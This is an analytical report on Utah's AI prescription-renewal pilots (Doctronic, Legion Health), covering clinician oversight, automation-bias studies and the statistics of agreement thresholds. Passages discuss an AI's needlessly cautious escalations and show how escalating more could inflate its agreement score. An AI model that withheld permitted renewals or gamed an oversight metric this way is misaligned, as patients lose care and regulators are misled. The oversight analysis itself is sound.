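The severity of the disagreements is in some ways the most reassuring result. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had analyzed cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and had placed them in three risk categories: "no risk," "minor risk," and "minor-to-moderate risk." The state's later summary for the medical board also described the risk in the disagreements as generally mild.

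If the ratings are right, most of the disagreements concerned details or precautions, not dangerous prescriptions. But Doctronic provided the analyses. The spring update also drew on only two monthly reports, so its ratings may not cover every disagreement in the May data sheet. Nor can they cover cases in which the physician approved the AI's mistake. Rating the severity of errors found in the random second readings described above would show how serious those missed mistakes were.

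The spring update also stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. This is weak evidence about how the AI would perform alone, because a physician was still approving every prescription, so a bad recommendation could harm a patient only if the physician missed it. Some harm could also have gone unreported, since Doctronic is not required to contact patients after a renewal.

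In a separate test, an outside team deliberately tried to make the system misbehave (red teaming) and identified potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. An agreement rate provides little information about this kind of risk, because most patients who want a blood-pressure drug are not trying to deceive the software.

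The Office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It had received favorable anecdotes about service in several languages, availability at any hour, immediate answers and, in some cases, more thorough medical histories. Some pharmacists found the service convenient when a patient needed a prescription reauthorized. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts." Repeat use suggests that patients like the service, but it cannot show whether they take their drugs more regularly or stay healthier, which were the main benefits cited in favor of the pilot.

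### The pilot's status in late 2026

Doctronic hoped to leave phase one soon after these results. On July 14, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every refill order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the pilot was still in phase one. By early November, no announcement had appeared that any medication group had entered phase two.

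The independent review also appears to have remained unpublished at that point. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced outside evaluators for its clinical AI program on October 5. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, evaluators approved by the Office will vet new proposals. This vetting could improve future pilots, but it does not replace publishing the review of Doctronic's data.

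The pilot kept changing in the meantime. The slides for the medical board list only one drug removed from the formulary, so the Office probably removed butalbital and flecainide at different times. That would explain why Fierce Healthcare counted 191 drugs in August.

It is less clear whether the agreement itself is still in force. Its initial 12 months ended around October 24, 2026, with the question of an extension still open. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), published on November 4, reported that Utah had "kept the program" after the medical board objected, but this describes the state's response to the objection and does not mention an extension.

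The status of phase two, the independent review and the extension is therefore unconfirmed as of December 2026. If the Office did not extend the agreement, the state's relief has ended and the ordinary rules apply to Doctronic again. The Office's annual report to the Legislature, due before November 30, must list the agreements in place, so it should show whether Doctronic's is one of them.

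## Experiments on clinicians who check AI decisions

Doctronic's physicians held back 9% of the renewals that its AI recommended. What this implies about the AI depends on how many of its mistakes the physicians noticed. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of its decisions. The reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong decisions and object to a share *f* of the correct ones. The agreement rate is then:

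A = 1 − e × d − (1 − e) × f

If the physicians caught every unsuitable renewal and never objected to a suitable one, 9% of the renewals were unsuitable. If they caught only half, 18% were unsuitable, and all of these would reach a pharmacy in autonomous operation. The AI could also be more accurate than its score. If physicians caught half of the unsuitable renewals but also objected to 8% of the suitable ones, an AI that was wrong in only 2% of cases would still score about 91%.

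A pilot's reports usually give A alone. To measure *d* and *f*, researchers need cases whose right answer they already know.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two forms. In an error of commission, the clinician follows bad advice, for example by approving a renewal that the AI should have refused. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, for example by overlooking a missing blood test that the AI did not flag. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely.

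Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. It doesn't require trust in machines, since a colleague's opinion can also cause it. A physician who would otherwise have waited for a lab result may find a renewal acceptable when "renew" is already on the screen.

Both could raise agreement even if the AI did not improve, and the problem also occurs outside laboratories. In one study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. The mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%.

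### When the AI is wrong on purpose

In the experiment closest to Utah's pre-issuance review, physicians checked replies to patient messages rather than prescriptions. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which the physicians could edit before sending. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with them adequately, and that 35–45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

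If 14 of 20 physicians miss a typical error, *d* is 30%. Reviewers like these would agree with 98.5% of the decisions of an AI that was wrong in 5% of cases, provided they approved all its correct ones. But the simulation was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how many errors the same physicians would have made writing the replies themselves.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, describe a randomized trial of automation bias in physicians using a language model. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted for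 three of the six cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports mean diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

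These averages cover all six cases. If the three unaltered recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss came entirely from the other three cases and averaged about 28 points across them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

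Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct classifications from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reviewers in a pilot might develop the same kind of trust if the AI is nearly always right during a long first phase.

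Asking the AI to justify its advice may not stop bad advice from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Citations can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in only 31 of 48 decisions (64.6%). Physicians kept it in 8 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one source supported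 the wrong answer, and in 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support.

The researchers did not assign those judgments at random. A physician already inclined to believe the AI might have been more likely both to see support in its sources and to change the answer, so the gap may overstate the effect of the citations.

### When checking works

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 of these, or one in ten, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. Pathologists may have accepted other wrong predictions in cases they would have misjudged anyway, but they still did far better than the physicians who reviewed draft messages.

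Pharmacists also benefited from correct advice in a simulated task in which they checked whether the drug in an image matched the prescription. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports that they rejected 81.2% of wrong drugs without help, which shows that reviewers miss errors even when no AI is influencing them. When an AI correctly advised rejection, they rejected 91.8% or 96.1%, depending on how it displayed its advice.

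Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the opinions of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A pilot could use such ratings to draw physicians' attention to doubtful cases, although a green light on a wrong decision might make them less careful.

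Part of the variation is probably due to the type of evidence the clinician has. A pathologist has the slide and a pharmacist has a picture of the pill, so each can check the AI's answer directly. A physician reviewing a Doctronic renewal mostly has the patient's answers, and would have to notice any question the AI failed to ask, which is harder than noticing a wrong answer.

People tend to miss rare targets, so the frequency of the AI's errors also matters. *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms* lists this tendency as a possible contributor to missed breast cancers. The AI was wrong in 22% of the drafts in the message study and in half of the altered set of cases in the ChatGPT-4o trial, but in only 2.3% of the pathology observations. Reviewers in a pilot might therefore do worse than these experiments suggest once the AI's errors become rare. The pathology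 result shows that reviewers can still do well when errors are rare, at least if the evidence is in front of them.

### Google's g-AMIE study

Google has tested something close to pre-issuance review on whole consultations. Its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a conversational AI that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) evaluates a version called g-AMIE, which takes the patient's history but must not give individual medical advice. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician can read the transcript, edit the note and message, and then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

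Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had prepared them, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

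Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a full text consultation, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. Reviewing g-AMIE's longer notes took slightly more time than reviewing the human clinicians' notes. The panel rated the overall quality of the reviewed consultation favorably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35% for the early-career physicians.

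The reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits, and the same share of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Yet an automated rating found the leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of g-AMIE's cases and only 63.3% of theirs. A regulator who saw only the acceptance rates would have concluded that the two performed equally well. Acceptance is a looser test than agreement, since a physician may edit a message heavily before sending it, but a pilot that counted edited decisions as agreements would have the same problem.

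The physicians' edits did not reliably improve g-AMIE's work. They failed to improve the quality of its diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. In 43.3% of cases, the panel thought the physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately. However, the physicians consistently corrected fabricated or misstated details in g-AMIE's work, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up.

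Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disappointing edits. The physicians had no specific training, could not contact the patient directly, and may have disagreed with the panel about what a good note contains. Strong initial diagnoses also left less room for improvement. The study did not plant errors, so it could not measure how often physicians catch them, and its patients were actors. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and all the authors declared that they were Alphabet employees.

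Google has since taken AMIE into a real clinic, in a project with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, March 2026) describes the project, in which AMIE took patients' histories and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss. Li, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call it a single-arm feasibility study, meaning that every patient used the AI, with no comparison group. This design can help show whether the process is workable, but not whether physician oversight improves the resulting decisions.

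### Three ways to arrange a review

| Design | Physician work per case | Meaning of the agreement rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the AI's decision | One reading | How often a physician accepts the decision | Automation bias and anchoring can raise it |
| Reviewer decides first | One reading and a recorded decision, then a comparison | How often a physician would have made the same decision | Takes longer, and the reviewer may still depend on the AI's history |
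| Two reviewers decide independently | Two readings, plus a third opinion if they differ | How often the AI agrees with each physician, and they with each other | Costs the most, and both may miss the same error |

The first design is unblinded, meaning the reviewer knows the decision under review. It is the cheapest design, and Doctronic's physicians use it in phase one. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* notes that second reviews of pathology diagnoses within an institution probably understate errors, partly because the reviewer often knows the original diagnosis.

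In the second design, the reviewer doesn't see the AI's opinion at first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this order and the reverse with 70 clinicians who diagnosed written cases using a customized GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they decided before consulting it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%.

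Deciding first did not make clinicians more accurate, and the group that saw the AI first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI's advice was generally good, and the researchers had not planted errors in it. Being influenced by the AI is mostly helpful under those conditions. It is still a problem for a regulator trying to measure the AI, because the physician's opinion is no longer an independent check.

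Deciding before the AI added a modest amount of time. Participants took an average of 688 seconds per case when they decided first, compared with 631 when the AI went first. The average for deciding first rose to 723 seconds once the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. Deciding first would reduce the time saved by AI review more in a renewal service, where many cases need only a quick reading.

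The trial also found that the AI anchored on the clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had answered first. The AI therefore has to record its decision before it sees the physician's, or the agreement rate will partly measure the AI's tendency to copy the physician.

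Under the second design, a pilot should report agreement with the physician's first answer separately from agreement with the final one. In the dermatology study, the physician was initially wrong and the AI was right in 171 decisions, and the physician switched to the AI's answer in 110 of them. Those 110 decisions count as agreement only when the AI is compared with the physician's final answer. The final answer may be better for the patient, but only the first shows what the physician would have done alone.

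The third design also measures how often physicians agree with each other, a baseline that the other two designs lack and that Doctronic's second reading of disputed cases could not provide. Independent readings can also help estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are found by both. The second reviewer has then found 60% of the first reviewer's errors (18 of 30). If the second reviewer also found 60% of all errors, the total is about 24 / 0.6 = 40. Together the reviewers found 36, so about four remain.

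This calculation assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to find a given error whether or not the other has found it. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find, so the true total is higher than the calculated one. In the retrospective mammogram review, for example, reviewers examined earlier breast screening scans, initially read as negative, from women with confirmed breast cancer. They classified 39 (19%) as showing a clearly visible tumor that the normal double reading had missed. These reviewers knew the scans were unusually difficult, which may have made the tumors easier to spot.

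A pilot could combine the designs to save money. Physicians could review most cases with the AI's decision visible and decide a random tenth before seeing it. If agreement were 97% in the first group and 90% in the second, this would suggest that seeing the AI's decision raised agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### Seeded errors

An auditor can measure *d* directly with seeded errors, which are cases known to be wrong that the auditor places in the review queue without telling the reviewers which they are. For example, the auditor might add 20 fictitious patients whose answers reveal a dangerous drug interaction, each with a recommendation to renew. If reviewers stop 12 of them, *d* is 60%. If they also find errors in 3% of the AI's real decisions, the AI's error rate is probably nearer 5% (3% divided by 0.6).

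Twenty cases give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the AI's error rate could be from 3.8% to 7.7%. With 200 seeded cases and 120 caught, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to about 53% to 67%. The calculation also works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

Airports use this method routinely. Software inserts images of weapons and other threats into X-rays of real baggage, so supervisors can measure screeners' performance on the job and give them regular feedback. The method may also show whether attention fades during a shift. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* identifies only four studies of this in real workplaces. In one, radar operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes. Another mixed simulated data into live air traffic and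 found no decline among 16 operators.

In the clearest clinical example, researchers seeded errors while developing an automated tool for planning radiotherapy. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* reports that five radiation therapists caught an average of 87% of the errors in CT scans. Four caught every error. The fifth noticed them all and said so aloud, but was distracted and approved the scans anyway. In a later step, none of the physicists noticed that a patient's scan had slices missing. The test had very few reviewers, but it showed that a reviewer can miss an error, or notice it and still approve the scan. Better knowledge of the errors would not have solved the second problem. Because this was a development exercise, it does not show that a clinic could seed errors into its live queue in the same way.

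In a prescription pilot, the software would have to block any seeded order that a physician approved before it reached a pharmacy. The fictitious patients would also have to be convincing. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that airport screeners recognized some inserted threats by visual flaws or by placements that no real attacker would choose. If physicians similarly learned to recognize the fictitious patients, they would catch seeded errors more often than real ones, and the auditor would underestimate how often the AI was wrong.

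## Legion Health: psychiatric renewals with 98 and 99 percent thresholds

Utah's second renewal pilot, with the virtual psychiatric clinic Legion Health, has the numeric thresholds that Doctronic's contract lacks. Legion signed an agreement with the state in mid-March 2026 that lets its AI renew certain psychiatric prescriptions. Reviewers must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before monthly samples replace full review.

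The pilot had not begun by early December 2026, so it had no results. Hart reported in April, in *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*, that the pilot would start that month, although the company then had only a waitlist for its $19-a-month subscription. On December 2, Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that Legion still planned to launch by the end of the year.

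The delay matters because the state granted relief for only 12 months. If the term runs from the last signature, as Doctronic's does, it ends in mid-March 2027. If Legion launched on December 31, it would have about 75 days left and would need about 17 requests a day to complete its 1,250 reviewed cases. State law allows extensions, but the Office might have to decide whether to grant one before the AI had renewed many prescriptions alone.

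### Which drugs and which patients

TechRepublic named 13 drugs from the full agreement. Five are SSRIs, the most widely used type of antidepressant: fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, citalopram and paroxetine. Three are SNRIs, a related type: venlafaxine XR, desvenlafaxine and duloxetine. The other five are bupropion, trazodone, mirtazapine, buspirone and hydroxyzine. Hart counted 15 drugs, and part of the difference may come from counting bupropion twice, since TechRepublic listed it in two slow-release forms.

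The agreement excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines, sleeping pills, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate and clozapine. It also excludes any drug that needs new lab work or a heart tracing before it can be renewed safely. This last exclusion removes a common source of dispute in the Doctronic pilot, where physicians sometimes wanted lab results that the AI could not supply. Legion's AI could score higher than Doctronic's simply because its cases are easier.

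Sertraline is also on Doctronic's list, so its renewals can become autonomous in Utah under two sets of rules, one with numeric thresholds and one without. The two programs are consistent only in their general design, though the state presents them as having "consistent safety standards."

Patients must be Utah residents, physically in the state, and stable on a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. According to Hart, a recent change of dose or medication disqualifies them, as does a psychiatric hospitalization within the past year. They must also check in with a health care provider every 10 refills or every six months, whichever comes first. For patients who refill monthly, that means every six months.

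A patient opts in, proves their identity and shows that they have a prescription, for example with a photograph of the bottle. The AI then asks about symptoms, side effects and how well the drug is working. It can renew the prescription at the same dose, but cannot start, switch or adjust a drug.

### What forces an escalation

The AI must escalate if it finds any of these:

- suicidal thoughts or signs of self-harm
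- signs of mania, or of hypomania, its milder form
- pregnancy or a related change
- severe side effects
- worsening symptoms
- a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription

Patients can ask for a human review at any point, and pharmacists can refer a case too.

Mania may be the hardest of these to detect. Antidepressants can trigger it in people with bipolar disorder, including those who have only been diagnosed with depression. Someone entering a manic episode often feels unusually well and may sincerely tell the AI that the drug is working.

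Summaries of the agreement also differ on how quickly a person sees an escalated case. The Utah Department of Commerce describes escalation as immediate, while TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews must reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, so a case that the AI flags on Friday afternoon could enter the queue as late as Wednesday. Both accounts can be true if the AI stops the renewal at once and the patient then waits for a clinician, but three working days would be too long a wait for someone with suicidal thoughts.

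### What the thresholds count

An agreement rate above 98% allows at most 4 disagreements in 250 renewals, and a rate above 99% allows at most 9 in 1,000. The higher threshold makes sense for the retrospective phase, when errors can reach patients.

Neither the state's summary nor TechRepublic's account defines agreement. Neither explains how to count a reviewer who would approve the renewal after asking one more question, or whether escalated cases count. If Legion's AI escalated 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did, it would escalate 70 of the first 250 and renew 180. The threshold would then apply to either 180 or 250 cases, depending on whether escalated cases count.

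| Counting rule | Cases counted | Disputed renewals allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave escalations out | 180 | 3 |
| Count every escalation as correct | 250 | 4 |
| Let reviewers judge escalations too | 250 | 4, minus the number of needless escalations |

If reviewers judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious, as Doctronic's physicians did, about 22 escalations would be needless, and the AI would fail even if every renewal were correct. A cautious system can therefore realistically meet a 98% threshold only if needless escalations do not count against it.

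Counting every escalation as correct has the opposite problem, because escalating more often raises the AI's agreement rate even if its renewals are no more accurate. If the AI escalated 200 of the 250 requests, reviewers could reject 4 of its 50 renewals (8%) and it would still pass with 98.4% agreement. Leaving escalations out avoids both problems, but then the phase should continue until the AI has made 250 renewal decisions, not just received 250 requests.

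The reviewer's qualifications are also unclear. The state's summary specifies a licensed physician for the first 250 requests, but the Utah Department of Commerce's web page on the pilot and TechRepublic both refer to a licensed clinician, which could include a nurse practitioner.

A system that misses a threshold does not move forward, but neither account of Legion's agreement specifies whether the company may try again with a new batch of requests. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% has about a 13% chance of passing the 98% threshold in one attempt, but a 34% chance of passing at least once in three. A new attempt is reasonable after the company has fixed a fault, provided the earlier results stay on the record.

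The accounts also don't explain whether the retrospective phase stops as soon as the AI can no longer pass. The AI fails at its tenth disagreement, which would come after about 333 requests on average if its agreement rate were 97%. If the phase stopped there, the remaining patients in it would not get decisions from a system that had missed its standard.

### What a pass reveals about the system

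Reviewers see only a limited number of cases, so a weak system can pass by luck and a good one can fail. Let q be the system's true disagreement rate, the share of requests that reviewers would dispute over a very long run. The chance of exactly k disagreements in n requests is:

P(k) = C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. The chance of passing the 98% threshold is the sum of P(0) through P(4) with n = 250. For the 99% threshold, it is the sum of P(0) through P(9) with n = 1,000.

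| True agreement rate | Passes 98% threshold | Passes 99% threshold | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 97% | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

The 98% threshold reliably stops a system with 95% agreement, the standard the Office gives for its newer pilots. A system with 97% agreement would pass about one time in eight and begin operating autonomously. The 99% threshold would almost certainly stop that system later, but by then patients would have received some prescriptions that reviewers would have withheld.

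The 99% threshold is demanding because a system whose true rate of agreement with reviewers is exactly 99% fails it more often than it passes. A system needs a true rate of about 99.4% to have a 90% chance of passing both thresholds.

A system that narrowly passes may also fall short of the standard. With 4 disagreements in 250, the observed rate is 1.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate runs from about 0.4% to 4%. With 9 in 1,000, it runs from about 0.4% to 1.7%. If the state wanted strong evidence that true agreement exceeded 98%, it could allow at most one disagreement in the first 250, because a system at exactly 98% would do that well only about 4% of the time.

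These calculations assume that each request has the same chance of a disagreement and that the cases are independent. Real requests will not fully meet either condition. A software fault can produce the same error for several patients, and a patient who refills monthly may be counted several times. If the 250 requests came from 125 patients who each renewed twice with identical results, the reviewers would have only 125 independent cases. The interval for 4 disagreements would then widen to about 0.2% to 5.7%.

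The patients who sign up first may also have simpler histories than those who join later, and an update can alter the AI between phases. In either case, the agreement rate from the first 250 requests would be a poor guide to the rate in later phases.

### How the reviewers affect the result

The true agreement rate in these calculations depends on the reviewers as well as the AI.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 3% of cases. If reviewers catch every error and never object to a correct decision, the AI has a 13% chance of passing the 98% threshold. If they catch only half of the errors, the disagreement rate falls to 1.5% and the chance of passing rises to 68%, even though the AI is just as dangerous.

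Even an AI that makes only correct decisions can fail if reviewers are strict. If they object to 1% of its decisions, it has only a 41% chance of passing both thresholds. Doctronic's physicians asked for more information in 9% of recommended renewals, and agreement rose from 91% to 97% when approval by either of two physicians was enough. Legion may measure agreement differently, but if its reviewers asked for more information even a quarter as often, its AI would be very unlikely to pass both thresholds, however good its decisions were.

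The pilot could therefore pass without an excellent AI if the cases are unusually easy, the reviewers are lenient, or the definition of agreement is generous. Reviewers may also hesitate to record a fifth disagreement if they know it would stop the pilot from advancing. Seeded errors would help distinguish a good AI from a lenient reviewer.

### The rule of three

The state may be less concerned with the total number of disagreements than with whether any was serious. But even a clean record leaves room for serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

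(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For small q, the solution is approximately q = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors.

If the AI also completed the next 1,000 cases without a serious error, the limit would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24% (24 in 10,000). To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error, 24 times as many as Legion's two phases provide.

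The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, the limit after 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to 2%. They may have no way to notice some errors, for example if a patient hides suicidal thoughts from the AI and the reviewer reads only the answers.

### Why equal weighting hides severe harm

Both thresholds weight every disagreement equally. A reviewer's view that the AI should have asked one more question about sleep counts as much as a finding that it renewed an antidepressant for a patient in a manic episode.

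Suppose an AI cannot detect mania but makes no other mistakes, one request in 200 comes from a patient with signs of mania, and reviewers notice every such case. The AI's agreement rate is then 99.5%, and it has a 96% chance of passing both thresholds. On average, it would renew the prescriptions of about six manic patients during the 1,250 reviewed requests.

A safer AI might never miss mania but have reviewers object to 1.5% of its decisions over harmless details. It would have only about a 5% chance of passing both thresholds. These figures are invented, but any threshold that only counts disagreements can rank a safer system below a less safe one.

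Severity weights would give more serious errors a higher score. For example, a minor disagreement might count for 1 point, a moderate one for 10 and a severe one for 50, with a limit of 20 points in the first 250 requests. An AI with six minor disagreements, which would fail the present threshold, would pass with 6 points. One severe error would be enough to fail an AI, even if it agreed on the other 249 requests (99.6%).

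The weights would also need to cover needless escalations. Stopping paroxetine or venlafaxine suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea and anxiety, so a needless escalation may harm a patient who runs out of tablets while waiting for a clinician. It is much less serious if the patient has a week of tablets left.

Someone also has to assign each error to a category, and a company that wants to advance has a reason to choose the less serious one. Utah already has reviewers rate the risk of Doctronic's disagreements. Under a weighted limit, such ratings would help decide whether a company advances, so the raters should be independent and should not know how close the company is to the limit.

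A separate rule could allow no severe errors. Under this rule, the AI that misses mania would still pass the first 250 requests about 29% of the time, when none of them involved a manic patient. It would pass all 1,250 only about 0.2% of the time. But if the severe error occurred in one request in 2,000, the AI would pass both phases more than half the time, because changing the scoring rule cannot reveal an error that doesn't appear in the sample.

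Fictitious patients offer a more direct test for dangers that are rare but predictable. The state could present the AI with 60 who show varied signs of mania. If the AI escalated all of them, the rule of three would put its miss rate for patients like these below about 5%. Collecting 60 such cases from ordinary requests might take many months.

### Separate limits for each drug

A combined agreement rate can also hide a problem with one drug. Suppose 10 of the first 250 requests are for trazodone and reviewers dispute 3 of them, while they dispute only 1 of the other 240. The AI passes with 98.4% agreement, although reviewers dispute 30% of its trazodone renewals.

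A separate limit for each drug would expose this, but it would need far more cases. If the 250 requests were divided evenly among 15 drugs, each drug would have about 17. Even with no disagreements in those 17 cases, a drug's true disagreement rate could be as high as about 16%. Reviewing 250 requests for every drug would require 3,750 reviews before the whole list could advance, and patients might take years to request enough of the less common drugs.

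Utah's revised rule for Doctronic is a compromise in which each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions. Legion could do the same by grouping drugs that carry the same risks. The five SSRIs might form one group, while hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that some patients take for anxiety, would belong in another. Common drugs could then be renewed autonomously while a physician kept checking the rarer ones.

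### Objections from psychiatrists

Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, told Hart that the tool would probably not widen access for the patients with the greatest need. Only patients who already have a prescription and a treatment plan can use it. Kious said most psychiatrists would probably refill an established patient's prescription for free and without an appointment, unless they were worried about the patient or the drug carried a meaningful risk. Legion's AI must leave those cases to a clinician.

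State officials argue that part of the benefit is indirect, because automating routine renewals would give clinicians more time for complex patients. The Utah Department of Commerce reports in its summary that provider shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to behavioral health care. Legion's president, Arthur MacWaters, told Hart that the service was critical to expanding access for hundreds of thousands of people in shortage areas.

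Those figures measure the shortage, not how many people the pilot could help. The service would save clinicians little time in its first two phases, because a clinician must read every case. The eventual saving depends on how much time clinicians now spend on a routine refill, which is often very little if Kious is right. The service may be more useful to patients whose own clinician is slow to answer.

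A second worry is overtreatment. Kious said easy renewals could keep some people on psychiatric drugs longer than they need. John Torous, director of digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, said some patients benefit from long-term treatment while others do better if they reduce or stop it, which takes active management. The required check-in every six months limits this risk if the clinician uses it to reconsider the treatment.

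An agreement threshold does not help here. If the AI renews a drug that the patient no longer needs, and a reviewer choosing from the same short set of answers approves it, the case counts as a success. Agreement could be 100% even if patients stayed on unnecessary drugs for months.

Both psychiatrists also doubted that a chatbot can learn enough about a patient. Kious warned that it might not ask the right question, or that patients might not recognize a side effect or might give the answers they think are expected. He acknowledged that psychiatrists also rely on what patients report, but said they can notice what a patient leaves out and how the patient comes across. He also thought a chatbot might make it easier for people to adjust their answers until they got the result they wanted.

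MacWaters replied that "risks exist in any remote care model" and that the workflow "does not rely on a single self-reported answer to unlock treatment." He pointed to the narrow limits on drugs and patients, the AI's safety screens, the role of pharmacists and the option to escalate. The limits on drugs reduce the harm from a wrong renewal, but a patient determined to get a refill can slant several self-reported answers in the same direction. Legion could address this by showing reviewers every earlier attempt and changed answer, rather than only the version that succeeded.

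Kious wanted more transparency and more rigorous testing before people used the service. TechRepublic similarly cited a JAMA Health Forum analysis of the Doctronic pilot, which called for independent evaluation and public reporting of performance. Legion must report its accepted and denied renewals, agreement rates, complaints and adverse outcomes to the Office each month, but the state's summary contains no commitment to publish those reports.

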